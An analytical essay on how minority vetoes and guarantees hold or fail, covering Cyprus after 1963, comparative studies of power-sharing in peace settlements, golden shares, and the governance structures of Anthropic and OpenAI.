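The first appeal in the case concerned four young Turkish Cypriots whom the authorities had caught with loaded rifles in the Kyrenia mountains. A district judge had granted them bail, and the attorney-general appealed. Their lawyer argued that the new court had no right to hear the appeal. The constitution required two separate courts with neutral presidents, the vice-president had not signed the law that replaced them, and the government had not published it in Turkish. The attorney-general did not deny any of this, but argued that necessity justified the law because the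 old courts had stopped working and the justice system was close to collapse.

The judges agreed with him and overturned the order for bail. One of them set out four conditions under which the state may depart from the constitution:

1. There is an unavoidable necessity or exceptional circumstances.
2. No other remedy is available.
3. The measure is proportionate to the necessity.
4. The measure is temporary and lasts only as long as the exceptional circumstances.

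The ruling had a strong practical case, since fighting had cut judges and litigants off from some courts and a country cannot go without courts until its politicians agree. But the constitution already had an article that let the cabinet proclaim an emergency and suspend certain rights, though not the rules on the courts. The vice-president could veto the proclamation. The defence lawyer pointed out that the cabinet had never proclaimed an emergency. The judges replied that the article was inadequate for a crisis its drafters had not foreseen. The unwritten doctrine therefore gave the majority wider emergency powers than the written article did, with no Turkish Cypriot veto.

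The fourth condition was supposed to limit these powers, but Politis' *Doctrine of Necessity Still Underpins Cyprus State, 62 Years On* describes the doctrine as still in use in 2026. The doctrine was first used to replace absent judges. Since the 1990s, according to Papastylianos, the Supreme Court has also used it to make up for absent votes in decisions that require separate majorities, including changes to the number of seats in the House and amendments to non-basic articles.

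Politis also quotes the lawyer Antonis Stylianou, who argues that the doctrine allowed the state to survive and is no "blank cheque", because its conditions still apply. He adds that Cyprus has kept the 1960 framework because abolishing Turkish Cypriot rights could damage its international standing. This may explain why the majority never adopted a new constitution, since it could govern without the old guarantees while keeping the recognition that came with them.

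### Who broke the bargain?

The Government of Cyprus' booklet *The Cyprus Question* says the constitution "soon proved unworkable". In its account, deadlocks over budgets, taxes and municipalities threatened to paralyse the state, and Makarios felt compelled to propose changes for discussion. It says Turkey rejected them outright and the Turkish Cypriot leaders left the government, in line with a long-standing Turkish policy of partition. It quotes Küçük as saying "Call it partition if you like" to foreign reporters on 30 December 1963.

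The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, also an official and interested source, gives a very different account. It says that the Greek Cypriots objected to power-sharing soon after agreeing to it, refused to carry it out and then tried to abolish it. It also says that the Greek Cypriot side prevented Turkish Cypriot ministers and members of the House from attending, so their absence was not simply a walkout. The ministry cites a UN report of July 1965, according to which Turkish Cypriot members asked to return to the House and learned that they would first have to accept constitutional changes made in their absence.

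Up to 1963 the majority has the worse record. The Turkish Cypriots' veto on taxes was lawful, even though they used it over a different grievance. The Greek Cypriot leaders had refused to carry out a requirement on municipalities, and the court then confirmed that requirement. But the Turkish Cypriots had also backed out of a compromise that offered them generous terms, and the court annulled their municipal law as well. Both accounts of who ended the joint government could be partly right, since some Turkish Cypriots may have left willingly in January 1964 and others may have wanted to return by 1965. If the UN report is accurate, the majority was by then willing to let them return only if they gave up part of the guarantee.

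Papastylianos traces the conflict to the two sides' different views of the constitution. Greek Cypriots believed foreign powers had imposed it on them, so they saw changing it as an act of self-determination. Turkish Cypriots saw it as the basis of their status as one of two communities. Majority rule would have reduced them to the status of a minority.

### What the guarantors did

In the last week of December 1963, Turkish warplanes flew low over Cyprus, and Turkey's contingent of 650 soldiers left its camp and took up positions outside Nicosia. The three guarantors then created a joint force under British command. It helped arrange a ceasefire and began to patrol a neutral zone in Nicosia, although British troops did almost all the work. A conference in London failed in January, and the UN sent peacekeepers that spring.

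The guarantors did not restore the vetoes. A guarantor had clear grounds to act if someone tried to amend a basic article, but Papastylianos doubts that failure to implement one also gave it grounds. When the House abolished separate electoral rolls in 1965, Britain and Turkey sent protest notes.

In July 1974 Greece, itself a guarantor, broke the settlement. Greek officers, backed by the military government in Athens, overthrew Makarios to unite the island with Greece. Turkey's prime minister flew to London on 17 July to propose joint action under the treaty, but Britain declined. Turkey landed troops on 20 July and said it was restoring the constitutional order.

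The Greek military government fell within days. At the end of July the guarantors agreed in Geneva to hold further talks on issues including the vice-president's return to his functions under the 1960 constitution. When those talks broke down on 14 August, Turkish forces advanced again and took control of the north. Turkey had based its legal argument for intervening on a treaty that forbade partition, but the intervention ended in partition. In 1983 the Turkish Cypriots proclaimed a state in the north that only Turkey recognises.

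### What later plans did with the vetoes

Later negotiators mostly replaced the veto of a single office-holder with a requirement for some support from each side. The most detailed version was the Annan Plan, which the United Nations put to separate referendums in April 2004. It proposed a federation with a presidential council of six voting members, whose decisions would have needed at least one vote from each of the two constituent states. The Senate would have had 24 Greek Cypriots and 24 Turkish Cypriots, and ordinary laws would have needed support from at least a quarter of the senators voting from each side.

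Under the Annan Plan, a bill would have needed the support of six Turkish Cypriot senators if all 24 voted, so 19 could have blocked it. In the House of 1960, eight of the 15 Turkish Cypriot members could block a tax. For a list of sensitive subjects, the plan required the support of two fifths of each side's senators, so 15 could have blocked a bill. A Supreme Court with three judges from each side and three foreigners could have broken deadlocks. The plan therefore made vetoes harder to use and added the deadlock procedure that the 1960 constitution lacked. It also kept the Treaty of Guarantee. About 65 percent of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted the plan, and 76 percent of Greek Cypriots rejected it.

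Talks at Crans-Montana in Switzerland in 2017 broke down largely over Turkey's troops and its claimed right to intervene. The requirement for one vote from each community, known as the "positive vote", was also in dispute. Nicos Anastasiades, then the Greek Cypriot leader, later wanted to limit it to decisions that affected the Turkish Cypriots' vital interests, which would have raised the same question as in Bosnia of how to define those interests. Tufan Erhürman, whom Turkish Cypriots elected as their leader in October 2025, supports a federation in which Turkish Cypriots participate effectively in decisions. His predecessor had demanded recognition of two states, which would have made shared vetoes unnecessary.

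### Dependence on the weaker party

The stronger party is deterred from overriding a guarantee by what it would lose, which might include the weaker party's cooperation. Belgium's Flemish parties, for example, cannot lawfully form a federal government without French-speaking ministers.

Cyprus's constitution also required Turkish Cypriot ministers and officials, but the Greek Cypriots could keep the state running without them. They could form a quorum alone and made up most of the taxpayers and civil servants. Once judges had accepted the argument from necessity, a Turkish Cypriot boycott even helped the Greek Cypriots, who could cite it as the reason for governing without Turkish Cypriot consent.

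### Citizens who resist a breach together

The political scientist Barry Weingast described another deterrent to breaking the rules in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens. If both groups resist when the ruler breaks a limit, the ruler loses power. If only one resists, the breach succeeds, so the ruler tries to harm one group while buying the support of the other.

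Suppose the ruler takes 30 from group B and gives 10 of it to group A, and that each group loses 5 if it resists. If A helps B, it loses 5 and forgoes the 10, leaving it 15 worse off. B cannot succeed alone, so it gives in. But A may expect to be the next victim and to need B's help to avoid losing 30. Giving up 15 now is then worthwhile, provided B will return the favour. The ruler can foresee this and so respects the limit on what it can take. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing because they hold without an outside enforcer.

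This works only if the two groups agree on what counts as a breach. A constitution can help by defining a breach clearly, so that each group knows when to resist and expects the other to do the same. People who dislike each other can still cooperate this way, as long as each has something to fear from the ruler.

Cyprus lacked both conditions. Its guarantees on municipalities and civil-service posts were open to rival readings, and many Greek Cypriots did not regard the constitution as legitimate. They also had little reason to fear that Makarios would turn on them next, so they stood to lose something and gain nothing by defending Turkish Cypriot rights. Each community elected its own representatives, so no Greek Cypriot politician lost Turkish Cypriot votes by ignoring the guarantees. A common electoral roll might have given some of these politicians a reason to object. But Turkish Cypriots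 were only 18 percent of the population, so they could have been outvoted in choosing their own representatives, as Bosnia's Croats complain today.

### Force, territory and a guarantor

The weaker party may also keep some force or territory of its own. From 1964 the Turkish Cypriots had armed groups and enclaves that the government could not enter. The groups and enclaves protected them from direct rule by the majority but could not make the House count their votes.

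Since 1974 the territory in the north has given Turkish Cypriots more bargaining power. No settlement can reunite the island without their consent, which is why the two communities voted in separate referendums in 2004. But holding territory is most useful for threatening to leave. The more secure a group is on its own land, the less it needs a veto in a shared government, and the more the other side suspects that it does not want to share a government.

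An outside guarantor can make an override riskier for the stronger party, but only if it recognises the breach, has the means to respond and wants to restore the original bargain. Britain had troops on the island in both crises, but chose to keep the peace in the first and to stay out of the second. Greece's military rulers wanted Cyprus to unite with Greece. Turkey had the strongest interest in protecting the Turkish Cypriots and was willing to use force, but its intervention left them with a separate territory instead of their share in a common state.

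Relying on guarantors may also have weakened the bargain from the start. Papastylianos argues that because outsiders were responsible for preserving the constitution, the Cypriots had less need to develop the shared understandings that would have made it work. A minority that expects outside help can hold out for its full rights, and the majority has less reason to trust the minority with a veto if it sees it as a foreign power's client.

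## Checking the design against cross-country evidence

Turkish Cypriots could use their vetoes for little more than three years, while French speakers in Belgium have kept theirs since 1970. These two cases cannot show whether the design of the vetoes explains the difference, because Belgium was also richer and had no neighbour threatening to send troops.

Several political scientists have compared dozens of countries or peace agreements to find out what makes a settlement last, but most of them study power-sharing as a whole. A minority that gets a veto usually also gets cabinet posts, regional self-government or places in the army, so the record of the whole package does not show whether the veto itself helped or did harm.

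### Outside guarantors and political pacts

Walter compared 41 civil wars fought between 1940 and 1990. An outsider guaranteed a settlement in six of them, and by her count all six settlements succeeded. Only two of the other 35 wars ended in a successful settlement. Most of those 35 never reached formal talks, but nine of the 11 that did still ended in a military victory.

Walter argues that the sides in a civil war have to give up their separate armies to make peace, while states at war with each other can keep theirs. Whoever disarms becomes easy to attack, and a guarantor can protect both sides until a national army exists. The two exceptions, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit this explanation because the rivals there had no organised armies of their own to disband.

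Six successes out of six probably overstates what guarantors can do. Walter counted a very large foreign force as a guarantee if it brought peace, so her definition of a guarantee partly depends on success. She also counted Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, although the war lasted until 1990. Foreign governments may also prefer to guarantee settlements that already look likely to hold.

She found that settlements that gave each side political representation, veto powers and a balanced army needed only weak outside guarantees. In Sudan in 1972, Ethiopia's emperor offered little more than his personal word, but southerners got a regional government and half the posts in the army's southern command. In Lebanon in 1958, the settlement did little more than create a coalition cabinet, and 14,000 American troops backed it. A veto may therefore replace part of an outside guarantee, but there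 are only six cases, and rivals who could agree on a detailed pact may have been less dangerous to each other in the first place.

Walter (1997), in *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War*, argued that a settlement needs both outside troops and power-sharing. Outside troops can make disarmament safe, but they rarely stay long enough to ensure that the first government gives up power when it should. Dividing the important posts among the rivals is meant to solve that later problem. Of the 29 larger wars in this study, 13 led to a signed settlement. Eleven of these settlements included specific power-sharing arrangements, and seven of the 11 lasted at least five years. Only two settlements lacked such arrangements, and one of them also lasted, but two cases are too few for a useful comparison.

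Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie faced the same difficulty. *Powersharing and Democratic Survival* (Graham, Miller and Strøm 2016) reports that they found some form of power-sharing in all but one of 38 negotiated settlements from 1945 to 1998. They therefore compared settlements by how many kinds of power-sharing each contained: political, territorial, military and economic. Peace tended to last longer where there were more kinds. But the total does not show which kind helped peace last, and rivals who are already close to trusting each other may agree to more kinds.

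### Two attempts to take the package apart

Yılmaz's University of Kansas dissertation, *Breaking the Cycle of “Civil” Violence* (2007), came closer to testing vetoes separately. Yılmaz followed 144 cases since 1945 in which a civil war had ended, at least for a time. By the end of 2004, 77 had relapsed. Yılmaz estimates how different institutions change the risk of failure at any given moment, counting coups and mass killings as failures along with renewed war.

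In the main model, each additional "veto point" raised the risk by 16 percent, so three more would raise it by about 56 percent. Federalism or regional autonomy initially cut the risk to about 40 percent of that in a centralised state. Yılmaz thinks vetoes raise the risk because a majority may accept them while a war is going badly and want to change them once it feels safe. If the vetoes block every lawful change, the majority may turn to force. Yılmaz suggests giving minorities fewer veto rights in exchange for more of other kinds of power.

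The 16 percent estimate is shaky. It is statistically significant only by a lenient test, and when Yılmaz counted only renewed civil war as failure, it fell to 12 percent and was no longer significant. Leaving out settlements that collapsed within six months raised the estimate to 44 percent.

The larger problem is that the veto points Yılmaz counted are usually parties in the governing coalition or chambers of parliament that the government does not control. A country with a three-party coalition therefore gets three points even if its constitution gives no minority a veto. In Bosnia, Yılmaz gave one point to each of the three groups in the Presidency and another to the High Representative, who can override all three. The study is better evidence about governments with many coalition partners than about a minority's right to block a law.

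Graham and his co-authors, whose working paper covers 180 countries from 1975 to 2010, sorted 19 institutions into three groups:

- Inclusive institutions guarantee groups a place in central government. They include mutual vetoes, reserved seats, reserved executive posts, compulsory coalitions and mixed armies.
- Dispersive institutions move power to regions, for example by letting them raise taxes, run schools and elect their own governments.
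- Constraining institutions limit what any government can do. They include judicial review, secure terms for judges and protection for religion.

The next test was whether a democracy with a given set of institutions was still a democracy five years later. For an average democracy, the chance was 93.3 percent. It rose to 96.6 percent if constraining institutions were stronger by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much countries differ. Inclusive institutions made no clear difference across the full sample.

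In democracies that had emerged from a civil war within the past ten years, the same increase in inclusive institutions raised the chance of survival by 14.5 percent. Constraining institutions raised it by 12.5 percent, and dispersive institutions lowered it by 39 percent. But these estimates rest on only 22 separate periods of democracy. In one further test, inclusive institutions were associated with a lower chance of survival in countries with neither a current nor a recent civil war.

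This result does not isolate the effect of vetoes either, because a mutual veto is only one of the five inclusive institutions. Graham and colleagues combined the five because countries often adopt them together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The researchers also relied mainly on written rules. They list Cyprus from 1975 to 2010 as a leading example of inclusive institutions, although Turkish Cypriots had been unable to use their vetoes since the joint government collapsed.

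Yılmaz found regional power protective, while the working paper found it dangerous after a civil war. These findings may not conflict, because the studies measured different outcomes, and a country can avoid a new war and still stop being a democracy. Yılmaz also included dictatorships and recorded only whether regions had autonomy, not how much. Neither result is firm enough to justify a drafter's choosing regional autonomy over a veto.

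### Promises that the parties carried out

*Pathways for Overcoming Commitment Problems in the Transition from Intrastate Conflict* (Kumek, Duran and Çiçek, 2026) compares 34 comprehensive peace agreements signed between 1989 and 2012. It counts an agreement as successful if fighting between the parties killed fewer than 25 people in each of the next 15 years. Half of the agreements met this standard.

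The study scored every agreement from 0 to 1 on power-sharing, transitional justice, reform, international assistance and implementation. It then looked for combinations of these factors that usually went with peace, rather than estimating an average effect for each one. It found no single factor that was necessary. Power-sharing appears in two of the five successful combinations. In both, the parties also carried out most of the agreement and had either broad reforms or strong international assistance.

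The table gives a simpler count based on their published scores, with any score above 0.5 counted as a yes. For power-sharing, a yes means at least two of the three kinds (political, economic and military).

| Agreement | Largely carried out | Not largely carried out |
|---|---|---|
| At least two kinds of power-sharing | 9 of 12 succeeded | 2 of 11 succeeded |
| One kind or none | 2 of 4 succeeded | 4 of 7 succeeded |

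Power-sharing did well when the parties put it into practice, but agreeing to it without carrying it out did worse than having little power-sharing. Causation probably runs partly the other way, because renewed fighting stops people from carrying out an agreement. In Sierra Leone, for example, the 1996 agreement had international support, but the parties implemented hardly any of it and the war resumed.

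Kumek and colleagues did not score vetoes separately. Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement and Lebanon's 1989 agreement are both in the table's bottom row because they shared only one kind of power, although blocking rights were central to both. The table therefore supports a point about guarantees in general, which Cyprus's unfilled civil-service quota also illustrates, but it cannot be used to rank vetoes.

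### Why useful guarantees can look harmful

Leaving aside implementation, 11 of the 23 agreements in the top row succeeded, compared with six of the 11 in the bottom row. This difference does not necessarily count against power-sharing, because governments do not share power at random.

Suppose a country has 100 weak groups and 100 strong ones. The government excludes the weak groups, and one rebels. It shares power with the strong groups, and three rebel, although ten would have rebelled if excluded. A researcher who compares the two sets will find three times as many rebellions with power-sharing, even though power-sharing prevented seven.

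Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, built a model of this choice. A government either excludes a group or offers it a fixed share of power, and the group then decides whether to fight. Let p be the group's chance of winning, c its cost of fighting, x the share on offer and Ω, a number between 0 and 1, how far the group can rely on the promise. If the whole of power is worth 1, the group fights when

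- p > c, if the government excludes it
- p > c + Ωx, if the government shares power

If the cost is 0.1, the share is 0.4 and the promise is fully reliable, sharing power keeps the peace with any group whose chance of winning is between 10 and 50 percent. If the group values the promise at only half of what it offers, the upper limit drops to 30 percent.

The government gains nothing by sharing with groups that are too weak to fight or that will fight anyway. Even when sharing would prevent a war, the government may prefer to fight rather than give up the share. If its own cost of fighting is also 0.1 and the promise is fully reliable, it will share only with groups whose chance of winning is above 30 percent. The groups that receive a share are therefore more dangerous than most of those that do not.

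The bias can also run the other way. A government may exclude its most dangerous rivals because it fears they would use their posts to stage a coup. The groups left in government would then be less dangerous than average, and power-sharing would look better than it is.

To find out which effect was larger, Wucherpfennig used a worldwide dataset of 853 ethnic groups from 1946 to 2017. It provided 29,734 yearly observations, 10,644 of them with power-sharing, and 221 outbreaks of conflict. He estimated the government's choice and the group's response together, allowing for unobserved factors that influence both. In his data, power-sharing reduced conflict. An ordinary statistical model also showed a reduction but, because of selection, understated it by almost 20 percent.

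His result is the best evidence here that including a group in government helps to prevent war. It is much weaker evidence about vetoes, because he recorded whether groups actually held executive power, not whether they could block decisions. He also used population share to measure both a group's strength and its share of power, so he could not test what happens when a group keeps a guarantee after losing the strength that backed it.

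The same problem could affect Yılmaz's estimate for veto points. Minorities probably insist hardest on vetoes where they are most afraid, and those places would be at greater risk of war with or without a veto. Yılmaz controlled for income, ethnic diversity, outside enforcement and the way the war ended, but not for how much the parties distrusted each other.

### The argument over vetoes

Arend Lijphart, who developed the theory of consociation, thought that only a veto completely protects a minority's vital interests, because the majority can outvote the minority even when it has a place in government. He accepted that a minority might abuse its veto, but he thought frequent abuse unlikely. The other groups can retaliate with their own vetoes, and a group that knows it can block a threat has less need to use its veto.

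Donald Horowitz, a political scientist who studies ethnic conflict, objects that guaranteed shares give leaders little reason to moderate their demands. A politician who needs only one group's votes can win them by accusing rivals of weakness. Horowitz would instead make politicians depend on votes from other groups, for example by letting voters rank candidates so that a moderate can win on second preferences from those groups. The country-wide electoral district that Deschouwer and Van Parijs proposed for Belgium follows similar reasoning.

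Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild also think power-sharing hardens ethnic divisions. Wucherpfennig quotes them as writing that under power-sharing "a durable peace typically proves beyond reach". They favour "power-dividing", which takes some decisions away from government through individual rights and spreads the rest among separate bodies with different majorities. Someone who loses on language policy in one body may win on taxes in another, and no single group controls everything.

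The working paper's findings on courts and other constraints partly support Roeder and Rothchild. South Africa's property clause, which outlived the party that wanted it, is a good example of such a constraint. But the index of constraining institutions also includes bans on ethnic parties, which could outlaw the parties a minority relies on. The findings on inclusive institutions after civil wars are closer to Lijphart's view. None of these studies tests Horowitz's proposal. Yılmaz found that proportional representation made no clear difference, but it does not usually make politicians seek votes from other groups, as Horowitz proposes.

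McCulloch and Haymond ask the more practical question of which rules for a minority veto invite abuse. McCulloch's work on Northern Ireland and Bahtić-Kunrath's on Bosnia suggest that politicians use a veto more freely when they don't have to give a reason or face review. But two parliaments are too few to show whether McCulloch's open-ended veto with a high threshold would work better than Haymond's limited list.

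### Evidence that would settle it

If Lijphart is right, a minority with a veto should be less likely to rebel than an equally strong minority that has cabinet posts but no veto, and it should rarely need to use the veto. If Horowitz is right, leaders should become more moderate when they need votes from other groups, even if the vetoes stay the same. Roeder and Rothchild's view implies that courts and separate majorities should protect minorities at least as well as vetoes do, with fewer crises.

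To test these predictions, researchers would need to know who held each veto, what it covered, how many members could use it, how often they did and whether the stronger party overrode it. They could then compare groups of similar strength, or the same group before and after a change in the rules.

The studies discussed here contain little of this evidence. The working paper's data record mutual vetoes in 180 countries, but its authors did not test them separately. Wucherpfennig accounted for groups' strength but had no data on vetoes. McCulloch and Bahtić-Kunrath each recorded how politicians used vetoes in one country. None of the statistical studies separates groups that expect to decline from groups that are simply small, although Fearon's argument about why groups fight early depends on that difference.

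### Warning signs

The evidence supports treating these as reasons for doubt about a guarantee, though not as predictions that it will fail:

- The parties have signed the agreement but keep postponing the laws, appointments or budgets that it needs. The comparison of 34 agreements supports this best.
- Outside forces plan to leave before the rival armies have disarmed or merged. Walter notes that fighting resumed soon after foreign troops withdrew from Laos and Vietnam.
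- No independent court can stop the government from breaking the rules. This rests on the working paper's findings about democratic survival.
- So many parties must agree to a change that nobody can lawfully repair a rule that works badly. Yılmaz's results give this some support, but it is weak.
- A few members can block any decision without giving a reason or facing review. The evidence comes from Bosnia and Northern Ireland.
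- The stronger party can run the state without the weaker party's cooperation, as in Cyprus. The cross-country studies did not measure this.

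## Using special shares and charters in AI companies

A company's charter can give a minority disproportionate power more easily than a constitution can. It can create one share that outvotes all the others, or one that carries no right to profits but can block a merger.

An ordinary share combines a claim on profits with a vote at shareholders' meetings. Suppose a company has 100 shares that all earn the same dividend. A pension fund owns 40 shares without votes, so it receives 40 percent of the profits but has no say in decisions. The founder owns five shares with 20 votes each, and small investors own 55 with one vote each. The founder therefore has 100 of the 155 votes and can decide to move the company's factory. If the factory's town holds an extra share whose only right is to forbid the move, it can keep the factory where it is, but it cannot make the founder repair the roof.

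The town's share is a golden share, which carries a veto or special vote over named company decisions, whatever its economic value.

### Governments as holders

In the 1980s the British government sold many state companies to private investors but often kept one special share, called a golden share, with a face value of £1. Typically, a company's articles barred anyone from owning more than 15 percent of it, and another article prevented shareholders from changing that limit without the government's consent. The golden share was therefore a form of entrenchment, since shareholders controlled the company but even a majority of them could not open it to a takeover on their own.

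The government could also give up the protection. Its special share in the carmaker Jaguar was due to expire at the end of 1990, but ministers waived it in October 1989 and Ford bought the company. Anyone at Jaguar who had counted on the share to keep the company independent could not use it.

The European Court of Justice later struck down several golden shares because they deterred investors from other member states. In June 2002 it rejected France's rights over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. Investors needed a minister's approval before their holdings passed certain levels, and no clear criteria limited the minister's discretion. On the same day, the court accepted Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies. The Belgian minister could object only after a decision had been made, within a fixed time and to protect energy supplies, and a court could review the objection. In 2003 the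 court struck down Britain's share in the airport operator BAA. Unlike the Belgian veto, Bosnia's entity voting is not limited to a narrow subject, and no court reviews its use.

The US government obtained a golden share in June 2025, when President Donald Trump allowed Japan's Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel. The company needs the president's consent to:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or change its name
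- move production or jobs abroad
- reduce or delay the investment that Nippon promised
- close certain plants before agreed dates, apart from ordinary temporary stoppages

After Trump leaves office, the Treasury and Commerce departments will exercise these rights.

In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, which had about 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly told the chief executive that Trump would use the share to prevent this, and the company dropped the plan. As with Belgium's alarm bell in 2004, the threat of using the power was enough to get a concession. But a veto over closures does not increase demand for the steel, so it may only postpone the problem.

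The guarantees in Belgium and Bosnia restrain a majority that controls the state, but a golden share usually belongs to the state itself, which can already tax, regulate and prosecute the company. The workers at Granite City benefited because the president wanted the same thing they did. They cannot make a later president use the share, and a president could also demand a favour from the company in return for consent.

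### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, created special shares that no government owns. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

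Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The table is based on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, except for the number of directors, which comes from The Tech Portal.

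| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The founders, through a company called Founder LLC | 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the other three directors | No |
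| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | No |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company and expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Anthropic said in 2023 that it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's outside lawyers, explains that the trust's right to elect directors grew in stages and that the company must also give it advance notice of certain important actions.

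Anthropic's founders resemble the declining parties in earlier cases. They controlled the company when it was small, but their share shrank each time it raised money. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2 percent by the time of the listing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The holdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to about 1.7 billion shares for all seven founders, including some stock options, or roughly 13 percent of the shares outstanding. Class F still gives them a majority of the votes on general matters, and selling more shares to the public will not reduce it.

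Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can decide how to vote the Class F share. Those four together own about 7 percent of the shares. On a question that needs a simple majority, the Banzhaf index would assign Class F all the power, as it did for the United States on Intelsat's ordinary matters.

The drafters also had to decide who counts as a founder. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the prospectus notes that people often call him a co-founder, but he is not a member of Founder LLC and has no say over its vote.

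### What the trust can do with four directors

The trust elects four directors, but its shares carry no veto over the company's decisions. It cannot forbid the release of a model, and it cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. To remove him, the trustees would have to rely on their directors to dismiss him by majority vote, or replace those directors with others who would.

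The trust chooses four of the seven directors, so if one of them sides with the three whom the founders elect, the founders' side wins. The trust can replace that director, but by then the company may already have released the model or signed the contract. A golden share over releases would let its holder block a release before it happens, but the holder would need enough technical knowledge to judge each one.

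Because the trust elects a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent committees. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominations and governance committee, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. She is Dario Amodei's sister and one of the company's seven founders, and the usual rules would have excluded her. The trust was meant to keep the board independent, but its power to elect a majority has allowed an insider to join this committee.

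### Who can end the trust's powers?

The right to elect directors gives little protection if someone else can cancel it. In 2024, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The charter in force before the listing bears out part of this objection. According to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing the trust's share rights required, among other things, one of two levels of support:

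- Holders of at least 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock, 50 percent of the Series A preferred stock and 75 percent of the votes of the other voting preferred stock all agreed.
- Holders of at least 85 percent of all the votes agreed, leaving out the trust's own shares.

If the seven founders had equal holdings, any two of them could block the first route, since the other five would have only 71 percent. Any group with more than 15 percent of the votes could block the second, as the United States can at the IMF. But either route was enough, just as passing either of two tests is enough in a cross-community vote in Northern Ireland, so the trust's defenders had to be able to block both. The trust itself could block neither, because Anthropic's trustees had no vote in either count, unlike Belgium's French speakers, who vote on changes to their own protections.

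The trust may still have had a practical defence. Delaware law normally requires a board to propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it. The trust would eventually elect most of the board, and the directors it elected might have refused to put the change to a vote. Fortune (June 2026) still called the investors' power to end the trust by supermajority vote a "kill switch".

Class F changes who could use such a switch. If the rule now counts general votes, outside investors can no longer reach even a simple majority without the founders. The founders, with just over half the votes, would still need other shareholders' votes to reach a supermajority.

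Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the prospectus as saying that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The basic share rights do not establish this. Class F decides general votes but has no part in electing the trust's directors, and Class E votes only on limited matters, which the prospectus's cover does not list. Delaware law by default gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would take away its rights. Mowshowitz is right only if the charter contains a special procedure that bypasses these protections.

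Two other details make his reading plausible. The prospectus allows for Class T stock to cease to exist, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", as The Standard quotes it. Before the filing, the news site The Information reported that employees' shares would serve as tie-breakers on some issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). A general vote needs no tie-breaker because Class F already has a majority, but one would make sense if the founders and the trust each had a say on the same question and disagreed. This is an inference, and it does not show which questions those are or how many employees would have to agree.

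If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is safer from outside investors than from the people who run the company. If the trustees wanted to delay a model they thought was dangerous and the founders wanted to release it, the employees would decide whether the trust kept its power. Some might side with the trustees because they also thought the model was dangerous, or because they joined the company for its mission. But many own stock that a successful release would make more valuable.

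### What happens when the founders leave

Class F has a sunset clause tied to the founders' shareholdings rather than a date. According to The Information's report, the class lasts as long as three of the seven founders keep a minimum number of shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity. If the minimum is high, founders who fulfil that pledge quickly might lose control sooner.

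Once Class F is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms. With seven directors, only two or three would face election each year. This delays a hostile investor who wins a single annual vote. It also makes the board less responsive to ordinary stockholders, which is why large US companies have mostly abandoned the practice.

Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after enough founders have left, since nobody else would have comparable power. He also says it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The trust would then be stronger than it is now, but nothing guarantees that its trustees will agree with the founders who created it. The prospectus also provides for the Class T stock passing to someone who does not share the mission. The directors would still have to follow the company's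 public-purpose provisions, which leave them a good deal of discretion.

### Using a lawful power at OpenAI

OpenAI's board used this kind of power in November 2023. A nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying they had lost confidence in him. He returned five days later after pressure from venture capitalists, staff who owned valuable equity, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

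OpenAI's directors had the votes, but they could hardly run the company without the people they had defied. Those people could take their work or money elsewhere, so nobody had to break the charter to overcome the directors. In Cyprus, by contrast, the majority could run the state without the minority that held the vetoes.

Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients at the time that this could not happen at Anthropic. He may have meant that Anthropic's directors, who must consider stockholders' interests, would be less likely to act so abruptly. But the trust now elects a majority of the board, and a board majority can normally dismiss a chief executive. If Israel's promise were literally true, the trust would be of little use in a serious dispute.

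Anthropic also depends on outsiders who have few or no votes. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Amazon and Google each held stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. A supplier that owns non-voting shares can still press for a change when a contract is up for renewal.

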